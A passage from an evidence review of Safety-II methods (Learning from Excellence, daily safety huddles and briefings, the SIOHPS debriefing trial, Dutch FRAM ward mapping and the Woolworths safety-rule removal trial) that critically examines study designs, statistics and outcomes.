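Most of the other evidence is staff opinion, which is mostly favourable. In a survey by Kelly and colleagues, 93 percent of respondents agreed that excellence reporting can improve morale, and 87 percent that it can improve the quality of care. *Impact of the 'Learning from Excellence' programme in NHS trusts* (Kletter and colleagues, 2020) combined a survey with case studies and interviews, and found that staff thought the scheme had improved morale, motivation and retention. However, only 27 percent of those invited to take the survey responded, people who liked the scheme may have been more willing to reply, and Plunkett was one of the paper's authors.

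The 2025 review also describes a French study by Breinig and colleagues (2022) in an intensive care unit for newborns and children. In that study, 88 percent of respondents agreed that stress in emergencies had decreased, but according to the review, none of the changes was statistically significant. Malone, Hooker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the effects of learning from excellence*, found generally positive views at a hospital in south-east England, especially about morale and motivation.

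In the Norwegian study, 24 nurses and doctors discussed the scheme in small groups. Many had enjoyed being praised, and they had started to thank one another more in person. But some felt overlooked. Three doctors compared the reports to "likes" on social media and thought popular colleagues would collect more of them. Some staff hesitated to report good work because they worried about colleagues who never received a report.

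### A controlled study in Norway

The first controlled evaluation of whether the scheme changes safety culture took place in the same Norwegian recovery unit, which looks after patients waking up from surgery. *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) compared the unit's nurses with those in a surgical intensive care unit at the same hospital. Both units already used a method for reporting and discussing errors, but only the recovery unit added Learning from Excellence, in November 2022. The study used two rounds of the hospital's annual staff survey from before the change and two from after it, with response rates of 75 to 86 percent.

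None of the four measures changed significantly relative to the intensive care unit. Work engagement, teamwork and working conditions improved slightly. Safety climate, which covers questions such as whether staff discuss mistakes openly, got slightly worse. Birkeli had helped to introduce the scheme in the recovery unit, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the null result.

These results do not rule out an effect. For teamwork, the odds of a positive answer rose by about 34 percent relative to the comparison unit, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 14 percent to a rise of 110 percent. Around 90 percent of the recovery unit's answers on safety climate were positive before the scheme began, which left little room for improvement. The intensive care unit was also an imperfect comparison. It treated fewer and sicker patients, and it hired more staff in 2023 and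 2024, which probably improved its scores and could have hidden a benefit in the recovery unit.

The researchers did not measure patient harm. The only fall in harm in any of these studies was therefore at Wishaw, where praise was a small part of a much larger project.

### Praise and learning from success

Learning from Excellence combines two things that could work in different ways. One is positive feedback, which affects the person who receives it. A doctor who hears that a prescription was excellent may feel more motivated and write the next one with equal care. The Norwegian focus group study quotes Plunkett on this effect: "If you show people what they do well, they will do more of it". Feedback can work this way even if nobody understands why the prescription was good and the doctor's colleagues learn nothing.

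Learning from success means finding out what made a good result possible, then changing the work so that other staff can achieve it too, which should help even those who were never praised. In the Norwegian unit, two excellence reports described how everyone had benefited when specialists met to discuss a patient before the ward round. Nurses and doctors studied how such meetings usually went, tested a routine and made the meetings mandatory for the sickest patients. Staff agreed that this had made care safer because they could concentrate on one patient at a time, but the researchers did not check this against patient outcomes. Staff had wanted these meetings for a long time, so the reports may mainly have given momentum to an existing idea.

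This was the only improvement project of its kind in the first six months, and staff described most of the learning as superficial. One nurse joked about a report that praised a colleague for keeping patients moving, because its lesson was to keep patients moving. Nobody reported a more instructive case, in which a nurse kept a patient in the unit overnight despite the inconvenience and the patient then had to go back to the operating room. The nurse had noticed signs that, according to the nurse, colleagues don't look for. A proper discussion might have taught them what those signs were, which a thank-you message would not have done.

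Praise can also be part of a failure-focused approach. A manager can thank a nurse for reporting a near miss, or for following a checklist that the hospital introduced after an accident. The Birmingham project partly took this approach, because the team decided in advance what a gold-standard prescription looked like and rewarded staff for writing one. That is closer to checking compliance than to discovering how everyday work succeeds. The project's interviews did look for new ideas, but they ran at the same time as the praise, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The same problem affects the Wishaw study, because the "save of the month" made staff proud as well as giving them ideas.

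A trial could separate the effects of thanking staff from those of studying success by dividing wards at random into four groups. The first group would only send thank-you reports. The second would study cases that went well and change the work accordingly, without naming or thanking anyone. The third would do both, and the fourth would spend the same amount of time on ordinary staff meetings. If medication injuries fell in the first and third groups but not in the second, hospitals would have a good reason to thank their staff more often, but little reason to think that studying success had made patients safer.

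## Daily team reflection: trials in Sweden and Britain

Learning from Excellence depends on somebody noticing good work and filling in a form about it. A safety huddle, which is a short, regular team meeting about safety during a shift, takes less effort and lets staff discuss the day's work while they still remember it. Swedish hospitals commonly use a version called the Green Cross, in which staff discuss incidents and risks every day. The obvious Safety-II alternative is a similar meeting about the whole day's work, including what went well.

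### The Green Line huddles

A neonatal intensive care unit in Jönköping, in southern Sweden, started such a huddle in October 2018 and called it the Green Line. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros, 2022) followed the unit for just over two years. The unit had 16 beds and nearly 70 nurses, assistant nurses and doctors. It also had unusually good access to the theory, because Hollnagel, who was writing a toolkit for this kind of meeting at the time, worked closely with the people who developed the Green Line and sat in on an early huddle.

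The team was supposed to meet for five to ten minutes every afternoon. The person coordinating beds and staff on that shift asked open questions such as "How have we succeeded today?" and followed up with "How did you manage that?" Some questions were more specific, such as how the team had made sure that all the children got food. At the end, the team gave the meeting a colour to show whether they had learned from ordinary work, learned from a negative event, only reported a negative event, or not reflected at all.

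The unit surveyed its staff four times, first in the month the huddles began and last in December 2020. Staff rated eleven statements about safety culture from 1 to 5. Between 34 and 41 people replied each time, and the response rates were 59, 54, 56 and 44 percent. Most comparisons showed no difference. The huddles should have most affected answers to "In my workplace, we learn from what works well", but the median was 4 in all four surveys.

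The only significant change over time was for the worse. The median answer to "I point out when I think something is about to go wrong" fell from 5 in October 2019 to 4 in December 2020. This probably doesn't mean much, because the median had also been 4 in the first survey. Researchers who test eleven unrelated statements at the usual 5 percent level have about a 43 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference even if nothing has changed. The pandemic also began after the October 2019 survey, and Wahl and colleagues suggest that changes in management may have played a part.

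The survey is weak evidence against the huddles too. Most median scores were already 4 or 5, there was no control group, and the unit cut the huddles from daily to twice a week and then skipped some of those. The project began as improvement work, and Wahl and colleagues say they would have evaluated safety culture differently if they had planned it as research. They did not measure harm to patients.

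### Why success was hard to discuss

Wahl and colleagues also interviewed 14 staff members and sorted the experiences they described under Hollnagel's four abilities. They found many examples of responding and learning, fewer of anticipating, and only one of monitoring. In one example of responding, a very sick child arrived and drew away much of the staff. The remaining staff coped because a parent took on care that nobody had planned for and a colleague came over from the general children's ward. The example of monitoring was about watching individual patients. Intensive care staff do this all day, so they may have thought it too obvious to mention.

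The huddles seem to have brought out the kind of adaptation that interests supporters of Safety-II, but staff found it hard to learn from. They took good results for granted, and huddles that started from what had gone well tended to repeat the same points. One nurse recalled a team deciding that it had done well because people had covered for one another's coffee breaks, which was pleasant but taught them nothing. Wahl and colleagues point out that health care workers are trained to spot and report adverse events, and that it is hard to notice an accident that doesn't happen.

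The clearest safety benefit anyone described came from discussing a mistake. The unit stocked two dilutions of Narcanti, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids, and somebody had confused them. The team discussed this in a huddle, and when the same mistake nearly happened again, a nurse caught it before the child received the drug.

Some staff also thought the emphasis on success discouraged them from raising problems. "No one dared to say anything that was negative", one wrote in the last survey. If that were common, the huddles could have made the unit less safe. But other staff thought starting with good examples made it easier to bring up bad ones.

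Several of the difficulties would affect any huddle. Doctors attended less regularly than other staff, new employees found it hard to speak in front of experienced colleagues, and some concerns went no further because the people who could act on them weren't there. Staff preferred huddles whose leader believed in them and could draw out a deeper discussion. Wahl and colleagues conclude that leaders may need to know the theory behind Safety-II. But the unit had already trained all its employees in that theory and had help from Hollnagel, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the disappointing results. More likely, "what went well today?" is too vague a question, and teams need a particular case or task to discuss.

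### Daily briefings on British wards

An earlier British trial measured patient outcomes. In *Translating staff experience into organisational improvement*, Pannick, Athanasiou and colleagues (2017) tested briefings on seven medical wards, six in a London community hospital and one in a teaching hospital. They called the briefings HEADS-UP, for "Hospital Event Analysis Describing Significant Unanticipated Problems". Every weekday, doctors, nurses, therapists and ward clerks discussed the clinical and administrative problems of the previous 24 hours and agreed how to solve each one or whom to tell. A doctor working three-quarters time on the programme took problems to managers, followed up on the actions they had promised, and told the wards what had changed.

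The briefings were used to gather concerns, so the trial tests the effect of paying attention to everyday work more than the effect of learning from success. It is still relevant to Safety-II, whose supporters want managers to know about the ordinary difficulties that staff work around and seldom report as incidents.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design, but Pannick and colleagues did not randomise the order in which the wards started. They asked senior staff when each ward could best support the change, although because of turnover the wards didn't always provide that support. The wards already held a daily team meeting, mainly about discharging patients, so the trial compared the briefings with an existing routine rather than with no meeting.

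The main outcome was excess length of stay, defined as a stay more than 24 hours longer than those of similar patients at four local hospitals. This measures efficiency more than harm, although patients who stay longer have more time to fall or catch an infection. Stays were excessive in 26.3 percent of 6,518 admissions with the briefings and 26.0 percent of 4,927 without them.

Those figures are almost identical, but the adjusted result favoured the controls. After Pannick and colleagues accounted for time trends and differences between patients, the odds of an excess stay were 32 percent higher with the briefings. That would raise a patient's chance of an excess stay from 26 percent to about 32 percent. The raw and adjusted results differ partly because the odds of an excess stay were already falling by about 2 percent a month. The months with briefings came later on average, so they should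 have had fewer excess stays than the months without, even if the briefings had no effect.

### Did the briefings work when staff did them properly?

Pannick and colleagues had planned a second analysis of months with "high fidelity", in which a ward held briefings on at least 75 percent of working days and recorded at least 70 problems, the monthly median. About 55 percent of the briefing group's admissions fell in such months, and for these admissions the result reversed.

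In the table, a ratio above 1 means that the outcome became more common, and the brackets give the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Outcome | All months with briefings | High-fidelity months |
|---|---|---|
| Excess length of stay | 1.32 (1.10 to 1.58) | 0.79 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1.12 (0.91 to 1.37) | 1.11 (0.93 to 1.32) |
| Complications of care | 0.92 (0.56 to 1.50) | 1.28 (0.76 to 2.13) |
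| Incident reports | 0.97 (0.82 to 1.14) | 1.28 (1.12 to 1.47) |
| Incident reports by staff other than nurses | 0.89 (0.55 to 1.42) | 1.79 (1.24 to 2.58) |

Pannick and colleagues think that teams with high fidelity used the briefings to solve more problems themselves, while other teams wrote down their frustrations and waited for the programme's doctor or the managers to act. Interviews from a linked study support this view.

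If the briefings shortened stays in the good months but lengthened them overall, they must have lengthened them considerably in the remaining months, and it is hard to see how a half-hearted briefing could do that. It seems more likely that having too few nurses in a given month disrupts both briefings and discharges. Pannick and colleagues reply that they classified months, not teams, so the same ward could count as high fidelity in one month and low in the next. This helps to rule out the possibility that the best teams ran the best briefings, but it does less to rule out the effect of month-to-month staffing problems. They adjusted for the number of admissions, but they acknowledge that this is an imperfect measure of workload and that detailed staffing data are rarely available.

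The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a ward has more problems to record in a chaotic month and is therefore more likely to qualify as high fidelity. Either way, the overall result is a better guide to what a hospital should expect from adopting briefings, since every hospital will have both good and bad months.

The trial found no clear effect on harm. The complications in the table are pressure ulcers and certain infections, and a typical ward had only about one a month, so the overall result is compatible with anything from 44 percent fewer complications to 50 percent more. Incident reports rose in high-fidelity months, probably because staff were more willing to report, although staff who have time for briefings also have more time to file reports. If greater willingness explains the rise, talking about everyday problems helped the wards' failure-focused system work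 better.

Staff attitudes are also hard to interpret. At the community hospital, the average safety score rose from 59.8 to 70.3 among people who had joined at least five briefings and fell from 69.2 to 61.0 among the rest. At the teaching hospital, where the programme took longer to establish, scores barely changed among participants and rose from 54.9 to 75.1 among non-participants. Inspectors from the health care regulator watched the briefings at the community hospital and rated them "outstanding practice", but this rating is not evidence that patients fared better.

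### The SIOHPS trial

A newer Swedish trial, SIOHPS, comes closer to testing Safety-II. It covers 13 hospital units in two regions, Västmanland and Dalarna, and its name refers to combining the safety of staff with that of patients. Lohela-Karlsson, Ersson and colleagues published the protocol, *Effectiveness- and cost effectiveness of a structured method for systematic and integrated*, in October 2025.

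The method begins with training, which takes two hours for managers and about 45 minutes for other staff. Staff then hold a debriefing of about ten minutes at the end of at least one shift a day, and ideally every shift. They first reflect on what went well, what went less well and what was difficult. They then give the shift one rating for the work environment and another for patient safety. Green means a good shift, yellow means a risk or a near miss, and red means that someone was injured. Finally, they discuss what they learned. At least once a month, managers look for patterns in the ratings, search for root causes, and report back to staff.

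ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Structured Method for Systematic and Integrated Occupational Safety and Health*, a copy of the trial's registration, says the intervention uses a Safety-II perspective. The protocol more accurately calls it a mixture of Safety-I and Safety-II. The discussion of what went well comes from Safety-II, but the yellow and red ratings and the search for root causes focus on failure. If the trial succeeds, it will support the combination that Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite recommended, but it won't show whether discussing what went well contributed. The waiting units carry on as usual, so a benefit could also come from having an extra meeting. This is a serious possibility, because Lohela-Karlsson and colleagues cite earlier research in which team debriefings improved learning and performance.

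The units started in three groups at four-month intervals. The researchers used computer-generated random numbers to set much of the order, but they kept neighbouring units together and let some managers with strong reasons avoid certain dates or choose one. This may be why the registration lists the trial as non-randomised. The trial still improves on the British one, in which chance played no part in the order.

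### What SIOHPS can detect

The trial's primary outcomes are the number of days staff spend on sick leave and the share of patients readmitted within 30 days. Lohela-Karlsson and colleagues will call the method effective only if both improve, so they can't claim success on whichever outcome looks better. Secondary outcomes include stress, burnout, safety climate and working conditions, which staff report in questionnaires at the start and after four and eight months.

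Neither primary outcome measures harm directly. Staff take sick leave for many reasons besides unsafe work, and patients often return to hospital because a chronic illness has got worse. The questionnaires have only one question on patient safety, which asks staff to grade their unit from "failing" to "excellent". The red ratings would show on which shifts a patient was injured, but only units that have started the debriefings record them, so there are no control figures for comparison.

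The trial could also miss a worthwhile benefit. Lohela-Karlsson and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 12 units and 360 staff for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent change in sick leave, which would be a remarkable result for a ten-minute meeting. The trial might well not detect a 10 percent fall, which would still matter to a hospital. Their calculation did not cover readmissions.

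The trial will also have no controls in its last year of follow-up. The first group of units started in September 2024 and the last in May 2025, after which no unit was still waiting to start. The researchers planned to follow sick leave and readmissions for a further year because they expect these to change slowly.

They also plan to compare the benefits with the costs. If ten people attend a ten-minute debriefing after each of three shifts a day, the debriefings take about 1,800 hours of staff time a year, or roughly one full-time job.

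The British trial suggests that the researchers will also need to know how well each unit carried out the method. Göras, Ersson and colleagues published a plan for this in January 2026, *Process Evaluation of a Structured Method for Systematic and Integrated Occupational Safety*. They use the staff's digital tool to count debriefings, observe at least 26 of them, interview managers at the start and after four months, and hold focus groups after eight months. They also record changes in each organisation, which could help to identify the kind of bad month that complicates the British results. A unit that stops holding debriefings stays in the main analysis. One weakness is that the only observer is Ersson, who helped to develop the method.

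Ersson (2025) reported in a September presentation, *SamSa-projektet* (the trial's Swedish name), that all 13 units had started on schedule and none had dropped out. Managers followed up on the debriefings in different ways, which affected staff motivation. This resembles the complaint in Jönköping that concerns went no further than the huddle.

Göras and colleagues expected to finish collecting their data in early February 2026 and to start publishing results later that year. No results paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Syfrah, another site that copies trial registrations, lists only the two protocols as publications, and Uppsala University's *SIOHPS* page lists the project's end date as the end of 2026.

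Socialstyrelsen's *Indikatorbaserad uppföljning av regionernas patientsäkerhet*, an April 2026 report by Sweden's national health and welfare board, found that 13 of 19 regions had documented routines for adapting to sudden changes and for daily team discussions of risk and patient safety. A documented routine is work-as-imagined, so the figure does not measure how many wards hold the discussions.

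## Mapping everyday work: a Dutch hospital trial

A map made with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) can show how a ward's work differs from its written routines. In 2020, Dutch researchers set out to test whether showing staff such a map improves their work. They planned to include about 30 hospital wards, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented them from measuring the effect. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether FRAM makes patients safer. The researchers still mapped the work of 19 wards and asked what staff did with the results.

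### FRAM on one small task

Infused and injected drugs act quickly and their effects are often irreversible, so Dutch guidelines call for a second nurse to check the drug twice, after preparation and at the bedside. For one part of the trial, Van Stralen, Schutijser and colleagues interviewed 77 nurses about how they do these checks (*Tweede controle bij het toedienen van high-risk medicatie*, 2021).

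The analyst first lists the functions, which are the activities that the task requires. Here the nurse checks the doctor's order, prepares the drug, has a colleague check it, identifies the patient, has a colleague check again at the bedside, gives the drug and signs the electronic record. The analyst draws each function as a hexagon, with a corner for each of six aspects. For the bedside check, these might be:

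- **Input** (what starts the function): the drug is ready and the nurse asks for a check.
- **Output** (the result): two nurses agree on the drug, dose, pump speed and patient.
- **Precondition** (what must already be true): both nurses have signed the label.
- **Resource** (what the function needs): a second qualified nurse.
- **Time** (what affects the timing): the hour at which the dose is due.
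- **Control** (what guides or monitors the function): the hospital's protocol.

Lines connect the functions. The signed label, for example, is an output of the first check and a precondition of the bedside check.

The analyst then asks how each function varies. On eight of the ten wards, nurses had added a function that the protocols didn't mention. They decided, sometimes without noticing, whether a drug needed a bedside check. They were more likely to ask for one if the patient was unstable, the drug was unfamiliar or the calculation was difficult. They also considered whether a colleague was free, although this doesn't affect how much the patient needs the check.

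The next step is to trace how variation in one function affects others. The variations below come from the interviews, and the last column gives some plausible consequences.

| Function | In the protocol | In practice, sometimes | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the order | The order is complete | The doctor has left out the dose | The nurse rings the doctor and has less time for later steps |
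| First check by a colleague | After preparation | Before preparation, when only the ingredients are ready | A mistake in preparation goes unnoticed |
| Bedside check | A colleague comes along | Every colleague is busy | The nurse goes alone, or interrupts someone who is preparing another drug |
| Signing the record | When the nurse gives the drug | In advance | The record shows a check that never happened |

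"Resonance" means that small variations can combine. Checking the ingredients early is fairly safe if a colleague checks again at the bedside, and skipping the bedside check is fairly safe if a colleague has checked the finished drug. But if a nurse does both on the same busy evening, the patient receives a drug that nobody else has checked since it was mixed.

Finally, staff decide what to change. They could allow early checks only for drugs that will also get a bedside check, or make the medication room quieter so that nurses make fewer mistakes. The map can help them see these options, but it doesn't include how often each variation occurs or harms someone, so they can't use it to determine which option would prevent the most harm.

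### The trial as planned

*Can using the functional resonance analysis method, as an intervention, improve patient safety in hospitals?* (van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues, 2021) is a trial protocol covering three processes. Dutch hospitals had been working on all three since a national safety programme from 2008 to 2012. Preventable adverse events fell from 2.3 to 1.6 percent with that programme, but progress later stalled, which is partly why the researchers turned to Safety-II.

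| Process | Compliance indicator | Wards in published trial results |
|---|---|---|
| Screening older patients for frailty | Share of patients aged 70 or over whom staff screen | No results located |
| Second check on injected and infused drugs | Share of doses with a correct second check | 10, in 9 hospitals |
| Medication reconciliation at discharge (compiling an accurate list of a patient's drugs and resolving discrepancies) | Share of discharged adults for whom staff do this | 9, in 8 hospitals |

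The researchers invited all 74 Dutch hospitals and hoped to recruit ten wards per process. Two wards per process would start every two months, in a random order drawn by an outside statistician. Wards from the same hospital working on the same process would start together, and wards could rule out months when they expected an audit or a staff shortage.

On each ward, the researchers would interview about eight people and draw two maps, one of the work as the protocol describes it and one as staff describe it. They would then discuss the differences with the ward's staff, who would write an action plan.

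To estimate the effect on compliance, van Dijk and colleagues planned to use a standard model for stepped-wedge trials, which in simplified form is:

compliance = ward's usual level + effect of the month + θ × FRAM + chance

FRAM is 0 before a ward receives the intervention and 1 afterwards, so θ is its effect. Suppose one ward's compliance rises from 50 to 60 percent after its meeting, while compliance on the wards still waiting rises from 40 to 46 percent over the same months. The model would attribute about 6 of the ward's 10 points to time and about 4 to the intervention.

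The plan for measuring employee resilience was weaker. It was a before-and-after study in which nurses would fill in a questionnaire when their ward started and again at the end of its two months. They would rate themselves and their team on statements about, for example, coping with long periods of heavy work. Such statements are closer to measuring the psychological resilience of staff than resilient health care. Nurses may also give flattering answers. In the first survey on the ten medication wards, they rated themselves 3.76 out of 5 on average and their teams 3.54.

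The researchers registered the trial on 16 July 2020, after interviews had begun in May. Registering a trial in advance commits researchers to a main outcome before they have seen any data. The register entry and the protocol give different main outcomes. The entry in the Dutch trial register, Onderzoek met Mensen's *Third evaluation of the National Patient Safety Program in Dutch hospitals*, lists compliance and resilience as secondary outcomes, behind the comparison of the maps, what staff learned and the number of changes they made. The protocol makes compliance and resilience the primary objective. The discrepancy mattered little in the end because the researchers never obtained an effect estimate for either. But if staff had made many changes while compliance stayed the same, readers would not have known whether to call the trial a success.

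### What happened on the wards

The pandemic made the random order impossible, so wards joined when they could. Most interviews and meetings took place online, and some wards received only a recorded presentation. *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)* (van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner, 2026) reports the results for discharge medication and states that the researchers did not determine the effect on the safety indicators and could not repeat the resilience survey. Van Stralen and colleagues likewise could not measure the effect on second checks. A reader who finds only the 2021 protocol could easily think that a randomised trial took place.

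For the discharge study, the researchers interviewed 63 nurses, physicians and pharmacy technicians. *Medicatieverificatie bij ontslag*, a 2020 factsheet by van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and colleagues, had announced that 14 wards would take part, and nine of them did. Eight of the nine suggested improvements, but only one wrote an action plan. Three reported that they had already changed something. For example, one hospital agreed on a single procedure for weekend discharges, and nurses on another ward began looking up delivery times in the patient's file instead of ringing the pharmacy several times a day.

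In the study of second checks, six of the ten wards wrote action plans and three changed how they worked. One dropped the bedside check for short infusions and kept it for those lasting two hours or more. Another introduced a dashboard showing how often nurses followed the second-check protocol, and staff discussed the dashboard at the start of each day. Measuring compliance is a Safety-I method, which this ward adopted after a Safety-II exercise.

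Altogether, six of the 19 wards reported a change in practice. That is respectable for hospitals in a pandemic, but nobody checked whether the changes lasted or whether patients benefited. It is also unclear how much FRAM contributed. Most of the ideas in the discharge study came from obstacles that the researchers heard about in interviews and reported back, so an ordinary interview study might have produced the same ideas. Van Dijk and colleagues call FRAM a promising alternative to Lean, a method of improving work by standardising it and removing waste. But they did not compare the two, and they found that FRAM takes a lot of explaining.

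The maps are also limited because the researchers could not visit the wards, so what they call work-as-done is work as staff described it. None of the nurses in the medication study mentioned disinfecting their hands, and without observing them, the researchers could not tell whether the nurses thought it too obvious to mention or were not doing it.

### Compliance as a measure of success

The trial's main difficulty would have existed even without the pandemic. The researchers planned to measure success by compliance with protocols, but ward staff may conclude from a FRAM analysis that a protocol should change.

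Suppose the ward that dropped bedside checks for short infusions gives 30 short infusions and 10 long ones a day. If nurses used to check half of each, they made 20 checks for 40 infusions, and compliance with the national guideline was 50 percent. If they now check every long infusion and no short ones, they make 10 checks, and compliance falls to 25 percent. Care may well have become safer despite the lower compliance, because nurses now reliably check the drugs that the ward considers most important.

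The indicator can also rise without any change in care. One intensive care unit's protocol had already replaced the bedside check with a check of the infusion pumps at each change of shift. Its nurses reported second checks for 0 percent of doses, but they could have scored 100 percent if measured against the unit's own protocol.

Van Dijk and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They argued that compliance rates may not capture the complexity of clinical work, but that compliance could improve as protocol and practice converged, because more practical protocols are easier to follow. That is reasonable if staff keep the parts of the protocol that protect patients, but compliance rates alone can't show whether they did.

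How much this matters depends on how well each protocol protects patients. Medication reconciliation has reasonable support. Van Dijk and colleagues cite research in which it reduced medication errors and preventable harm from drugs after discharge, so more reconciliation would have been an encouraging result. The evidence on second checks is mixed. Van Stralen and colleagues found seven studies that compared them with single checks, and some found fewer errors while others found no significant difference. In one of the seven, only 1 percent of second checks were fully independent. The others usually fell short because one nurse told the other what to look for. For frailty screening, Oud, Wolzak and colleagues (2021), in *The predictive value of the 'VMS frail older patients' for adverse outcomes*, found that almost every patient on a geriatric ward screened positive, and that a positive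 result did not predict adverse outcomes. More screening on such a ward would therefore be very little evidence of improved safety.

Compliance with second checks was also hard to measure. In most hospitals the electronic record showed 100 percent compliance, because nurses could not continue without entering a check. The researchers therefore asked nurses to keep their own count for one shift. Average compliance by ward ranged from 0 to 69 percent, and on six of the ten wards individual nurses' compliance ranged from 0 to 100 percent. With so much variation and so few nurses, even an undisturbed trial could have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers had not calculated how many wards they needed, because they thought the assumptions required did not suit a small, practical study.

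These problems don't justify trusting a ward's own adaptations. Some nurses said that they skipped the bedside check out of habit, having done so before without consequences, and that new colleagues picked up the habit. Such experience is weak evidence that a shortcut is safe. If the check prevents one harmful error in every 2,000 infusions, a nurse who skips it 1,000 times still has about a 61 percent chance of never seeing harm. To find out whether a shortcut is safe, researchers need to count errors across many nurses, including errors the nurses don't notice.

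### The gap between describing work and improving it

Much of the research on everyday clinical work only describes it. Iflaifel and colleagues found ten studies that developed or evaluated tools for understanding how such work varies. Besides FRAM, several used the CARE model (Concepts for Applying Resilience Engineering), for instance to examine what emergency departments are supposed to do under pressure.

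The CARE model starts from a mismatch between demand and capacity. *Engineering Resilient Community Pharmacies for Chronic Care Management*, a protocol for a study of medication safety in pharmacies, explains that the two never match completely, so staff adjust, and their adjustments lead to good or bad outcomes. On some of the Dutch wards, demand could exceed 30 high-risk doses in a shift. If each bedside check took a colleague three minutes, 30 checks would take an hour and a half. When nobody has the time, nurses adjust by skipping checks. A FRAM map traces the effects of a skipped check. The CARE model draws attention to why staff had to skip it, which can point to different remedies, such as more nurses or fewer compulsory checks. Neither method predicts how much harm a remedy would prevent.

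Frailty screening is a typical case. Meulman, Merten and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing guidelines to daily practice when screening older patients*, interviewed 30 nurses on four wards. They found that nurses departed from protocol mainly because they lacked time or knowledge or because of the patient's condition. They also found that one delirium scale was poorly suited to patients with neurological problems. A hospital could use this finding to choose a better scale, but the study did not test whether doing so would help.

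Repeated descriptions of the same work eventually add little. An earlier FRAM study in two Dutch hospitals had already found similar bottlenecks in the second check, for similar reasons. National evaluations based on observation had also found that compliance with this step barely changed, from 53 percent in 2011–12 to 48 percent in 2015–16. By 2021 it was fairly clear that nurses often skipped the check, and why. Hospitals still lacked good evidence on which checks prevent harm, and van Stralen and colleagues recommend studying this with direct observation and patient records as well as incident reports.

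Descriptive findings can still influence policy. The Dutch *Position paper Veilige Toediening van Parenteralia in ziekenhuizen* (2024), on the safe use of injected and infused drugs, cites the 2021 evaluation's finding that nurses often skip the check and judge the risk themselves. It also notes that only a small percentage of doses carry a raised risk of harm from a medication error. If hospitals respond by requiring fewer checks, they could introduce the change a few wards at a time and compare medication errors there with those on the wards still waiting.

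## Removing safety rules in Australian supermarkets: the Woolworths trial

In 2015, the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths let 20 stores in Queensland drop every safety procedure that the law did not require. This was a much bigger change than in the Dutch trial, where one ward dropped part of a single protocol. In *The Woolworths Project*, Oberg reports that lost-time injuries (those serious enough for a worker to miss work) fell significantly in the ten stores that also held workshops on Dekker's Safety Differently programme, but did not fall significantly in the ten that only dropped the procedures. The trial therefore does not show that removing rules by itself reduces injuries, although some later accounts suggest that it does.

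### From a Dutch crossroads to Queensland

Dekker, who was Oberg's principal supervisor at Griffith University, describes the trial's origins in *Saídas* (2023), a chapter in the Portuguese edition of the 2018 book *The Safety Anarchist*. Dekker had been telling a group of company executives about Drachten, a Dutch town that removed the traffic lights, signs and road markings from a busy crossroads. Accidents there fell from eight or nine a year to one or two. A Woolworths executive asked what would happen if the company removed the safety rules in its stores. It took another 18 months to persuade other executives and the regulators, consult the unions, run a pilot and get ethics approval.

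Woolworths' safety figures had not improved in five years and had begun to get worse, which gave the company a reason to try something new. Employees described its approach as "launch and leave", because head office introduced safety programmes without checking whether they worked. Head office also sent every store a monthly safety pack with checklists for each department, activities such as team talks, and legal requirements such as fire evacuation.

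After a pilot in seven stores, the researchers divided 30 stores into three groups of ten for about a year.

| Group | Safety procedures | Additional support in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No change | None |
| Local ownership | Dropped unless the law required them | None |
| Ownership and engagement | Dropped unless the law required them | Three workshops and a change management programme |

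According to Dekker, the local ownership stores received no suggestions about what to do instead, and their only rule was not to hurt anyone. The workshops in the third group drew on Safety-II as well as Safety Differently. They encouraged managers to ask what people needed to succeed, and to stop measuring progress by the number of bad events.

No group in the trial held the workshops and kept its rules. If the third group really did become safer, the workshops alone might explain the improvement.

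### What changed in the stores

Two researchers collected 546 staff surveys and 270 observations. They also asked store managers to answer a weekly email for eight months, and received 550 replies. Thirty managers answering every week would have sent about 1,000, so they seem to have answered roughly half the time.

The clearest finding is that 19 of the 20 stores stopped using the safety pack. Managers could keep any parts they found useful, so they evidently thought little of it. One wrote, "Filling out the safety pack does not improve the safety result". They may well have been right, but having to chase colleagues for dates and signatures would probably make managers want to stop even if the pack prevented a few injuries.

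The survey results also favoured the new approach. Staff in both groups that dropped their rules rated their managers higher on empowering people, and staff in the workshop group felt significantly more in control of safety than staff in either other group. However, the researchers surveyed staff only halfway through the trial and at the end, so these differences may have existed before the trial.

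The researchers asked participants the same questions in the first workshop and in the last one nine months later. At first, many participants said that safety was out of their hands. By the end, time was the only factor they thought they couldn't control. This is a striking change in attitude, but one would expect people to give such answers after a course about taking control of safety.

Some changes were more practical. Stores in the trial groups believed that head office dealt with their requests for repairs and equipment faster than before. One store identified its badly made box cutters as a serious hazard and got to try different knives. Head office's safety specialists also went beyond their normal duties to coach the managers. These improvements could have prevented injuries, but replacing a faulty knife is a good example of Safety-I's "find and fix" approach. The store may have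 needed the extra independence to get the new knives, or head office may have paid more attention to stores in a trial.

### The injury result

Oberg compared injuries during the trial with those in the year before it and reported a significant reduction in lost-time injuries in the workshop group (p = .03, d = .86). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the trial made no difference. The effect size, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual figures vary. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large.

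Oberg does not state how many injuries the stores avoided, and the number can't be worked out from the effect size alone. The axis on the chart of lost-time injuries stops at 3, so if the chart shows the average per store, a typical store had fewer than three a year. If the standard deviation were 1.5 injuries, for example, an effect size of .86 would mean about 1.3 fewer injuries per store.

Oberg also does not name the statistical test. The table shows the p-value that each plausible test would give, calculated from the effect size and the number of stores. These calculations do not come from Oberg's report.

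| Comparison | Calculation | t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop group against one other group of ten | .86 × √(10/2) | 1.92 | .07 |
| Workshop group before and during the trial | .86 × √10 | 2.72 | .02 |
| Workshop group against the other 20 stores combined | .86 × √(10 × 20/30) | 2.22 | .03 |

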